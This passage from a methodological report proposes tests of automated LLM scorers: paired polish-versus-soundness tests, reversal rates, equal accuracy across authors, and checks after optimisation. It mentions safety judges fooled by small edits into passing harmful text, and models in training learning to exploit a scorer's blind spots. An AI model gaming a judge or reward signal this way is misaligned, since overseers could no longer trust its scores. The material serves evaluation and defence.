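| Flawed | 50 | 66 |

The substance effect is the average difference that soundness makes when presentation stays the same:

((70 − 50) + (80 − 66)) / 2 = (20 + 14) / 2 = 17

The presentation effect is the average difference that polish makes when the reasoning stays the same:

((80 − 70) + (66 − 50)) / 2 = (10 + 16) / 2 = 13

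This scorer responds to reasoning, but polish affects its scores about three quarters as much as soundness does. Polish also raises the flawed argument's score more than the sound one's, restoring 16 of the 20 points lost to the flaw.

#### The reversal rate

On average, the sound, plain version still scores 4 points higher than the flawed, polished one, but the scorer can fail on many individual arguments. If the gap is normally distributed across arguments with a standard deviation of 8 points, the flawed version will score higher in about 31% of cases.

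The reversal rate is the share of cases in which the flawed, polished version scores higher than the sound, plain one. A scorer that judged only reasoning would have a rate of zero, as long as every flaw is serious enough to outweigh any difference in writing.

A small test with no reversals does not prove that the reversal rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no reversals in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a rate of 5% and 59 cases, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so zero reversals in 59 cases show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 cases without a reversal. If one of the 59 cases is a reversal, the rate could be almost 8%, and researchers would need 93 cases with no more than one reversal to show that it is below 5%.

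The cases have to be independent, so 59 rewrites of one argument are not enough. They also have to resemble the work people will use the scorer for, because the result applies only to the kinds of arguments and flaws in the test.

Random variation in the scores can create or hide reversals. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from several models and found that at least one in five ratings differed from the model's most common one. Ties were also frequent. Averaging several runs shows whether the scorer has a stable preference for polish. If people will rely on a single run in practice, researchers should also report the reversal rate for single runs, with ties counted separately.

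#### Writing the four versions

The hardest part is changing the presentation without changing the reasoning. A model that polishes a flawed argument might repair the flaw, add a reason or make a hidden assumption explicit. Experts who do not know which version is which should therefore confirm that both sound versions are sound and that both flawed versions contain the same serious flaw. Checking 236 texts (four versions of each of 59 arguments) would take one expert between 20 and 59 hours, at the 5 to 15 minutes that experts took to rate a short critique in the LMCA dataset.

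Researchers should also vary length, confidence, tone and citations separately. Newer judges often mark down padding, so a scorer might add 10 points for confidence and take off 10 for length. If the polished version were both more confident and longer, its score wouldn't change, and the scorer would seem unaffected by presentation.

The flaws should include mistakes that people and models make in practice. A scorer might easily find a step that someone has deliberately reversed but fail to notice that the text overlooks an objection. If experts also score the texts, researchers can compare the experts' reversal rate with the scorer's to find out whether the scorer is more easily swayed.

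Several studies have run parts of this test. Hwang and colleagues added persuasive sentences to wrong maths solutions but not to correct ones. The researchers who trained the conceptual reasoning judge rewrote critiques without changing how sound they were. Lukassen and colleagues changed tone in one test and broke the reasoning in another. None of the three reported how often a polished, flawed argument beat a plain version of the same argument without the flaw.

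### Equal accuracy for people, models and both together

A scorer with a low reversal rate can still be more lenient towards one kind of author. To test for this, researchers need work on the same tasks by people alone, people with AI and models alone. Experts mark the work without knowing who wrote it, and the researchers compare the scorer's errors across the three groups. If the errors are the same, bias for or against one group cannot be creating or hiding an uplift from AI.

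Pooling the groups could hide a problem. Omar and colleagues found a similar effect among groups of raters in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed against Latinx raters.

A non-significant difference is not enough for a scorer to pass, so researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they can accept. The framework by Dubois and colleagues offers a better criterion, the region of practical equivalence, which is a range around zero in which differences are too small to matter. The scorer passes only if the whole interval for the difference lies inside that range.

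This can take a lot of expert marking. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a five-point scale, 100 pieces per group give a 95% interval of about ±0.17 for the difference between two groups. Even if the observed difference were zero, the researchers could not rule out a real difference of 0.15. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 takes about 277 pieces per group, and narrowing it to ±0.05 takes more than 1,100.

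Several studies have compared work by two of three groups (unassisted people, people using AI, and models alone), but none of them included all three. Mao and colleagues compared marks for students' and models' maths solutions, and Williams and colleagues scored medical answers by clinicians and by models. Chen and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted research proposals but had only 70 of them.

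### Checks after optimisation

The tests so far use work by people who were not trying to exploit the scorer. To find out whether it still tracks reasoning quality when someone optimises for its score, researchers should let writers or models do so and then have experts judge the results blind. If the average score rises from 60 to 80 while the experts' average rises from 60 to 66, only 6 of the 20 points are real improvement.

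Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to harmful texts led some automated safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. Researchers could make the paired test harder by giving writers access to the scorer and asking them to revise a flawed argument until it scores higher than the sound one. The calculation with 59 cases would not apply here, because it assumes a random sample and the writers are searching for failures. The researchers could instead report how many attempts the writers needed.

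Wen and colleagues ran this kind of check by having people judge a model's answers before and after training, but the studies of training against rubrics included no such check.

### Repeating the tests

A pass applies only to the version of the scorer, the prompt and the kind of task that were tested. In Calderon and colleagues' image dataset, every model passed on criteria about the colour of skin lesions but struggled with criteria about their shape. In the dataset about emotional support, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria. Omar and colleagues found that passing depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Evidence that a scorer can judge ethical arguments is therefore weak evidence that it can judge economic forecasts.

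Researchers should repeat the tests when the task, the scorer or its prompt changes, or when people start using a new AI assistant. When a scorer is used in several fields, Calderon and colleagues recommend testing it separately in each, correcting for the total number of comparisons and reporting how many the scorer passed.

Researchers can reuse a private set of expert-marked texts to test each new scorer, but some of the texts should be new each time, because people will gradually adapt to the old ones. Cooper and colleagues have tested successive models on the LMCA dataset. These tests measure agreement with experts, but not the reversal rate or the effect of optimisation.

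### How much evidence each use needs

The table combines these tests into a protocol for the three main uses of a score. The papers support individual parts of the protocol, but none proposes or tests the whole.

| Use | Most important evidence | Result that should rule the scorer out |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring uplift | Equal accuracy on assisted and unassisted work | A possible difference in error as large as the expected uplift, with no expert sample to correct it |
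| Screening | Correct order near the cut-off, and an expert check of rejected work | Frequent reversals near the cut-off, or too many good pieces among the rejected |
| Training a model | Expert checks after optimisation, especially of the highest-scoring work | Scores that keep rising when experts' marks do not |

The paired test helps show how much presentation could distort a measurement of uplift. Suppose half the work in each group is sound, and assistance raises the share of polished work from 30% to 70% without improving the reasoning. With the presentation effect of 13 points, the scorer would show an uplift of 0.4 × 13, or 5.2 points. Researchers might tolerate this error if they expect an uplift of 20 points, but not if they expect 5. If the scorer fails the test, they can still use it with a separate correction for each group, provided experts have marked enough work from both.

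When a scorer is used for screening, experts can judge a random sample of the pieces it rejects. If they find no strong work among 59 of them, then probably fewer than 5% of all the rejected pieces are strong, by the same calculation as for reversals. A funder who rejects 2,000 proposals could still be losing almost 100 strong ones, and would need a larger sample to rule that out.

A reversal rate below 5% would be reassuring at the start of training, but the model could learn to write the kinds of argument that cause the remaining reversals, so the developer would still need expert checks during training.

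For any of these uses, it makes sense to run the paired test first, because a scorer that often prefers polished mistakes will need replacing or retraining before the more expensive checks are worthwhile. The same scorer then has to take the remaining tests on its intended task. Published results cannot simply be added together, because they come from different scorers and tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, succeeded with restaurant reviews but gave high marks to the Polish legal judgments that the examiners failed.
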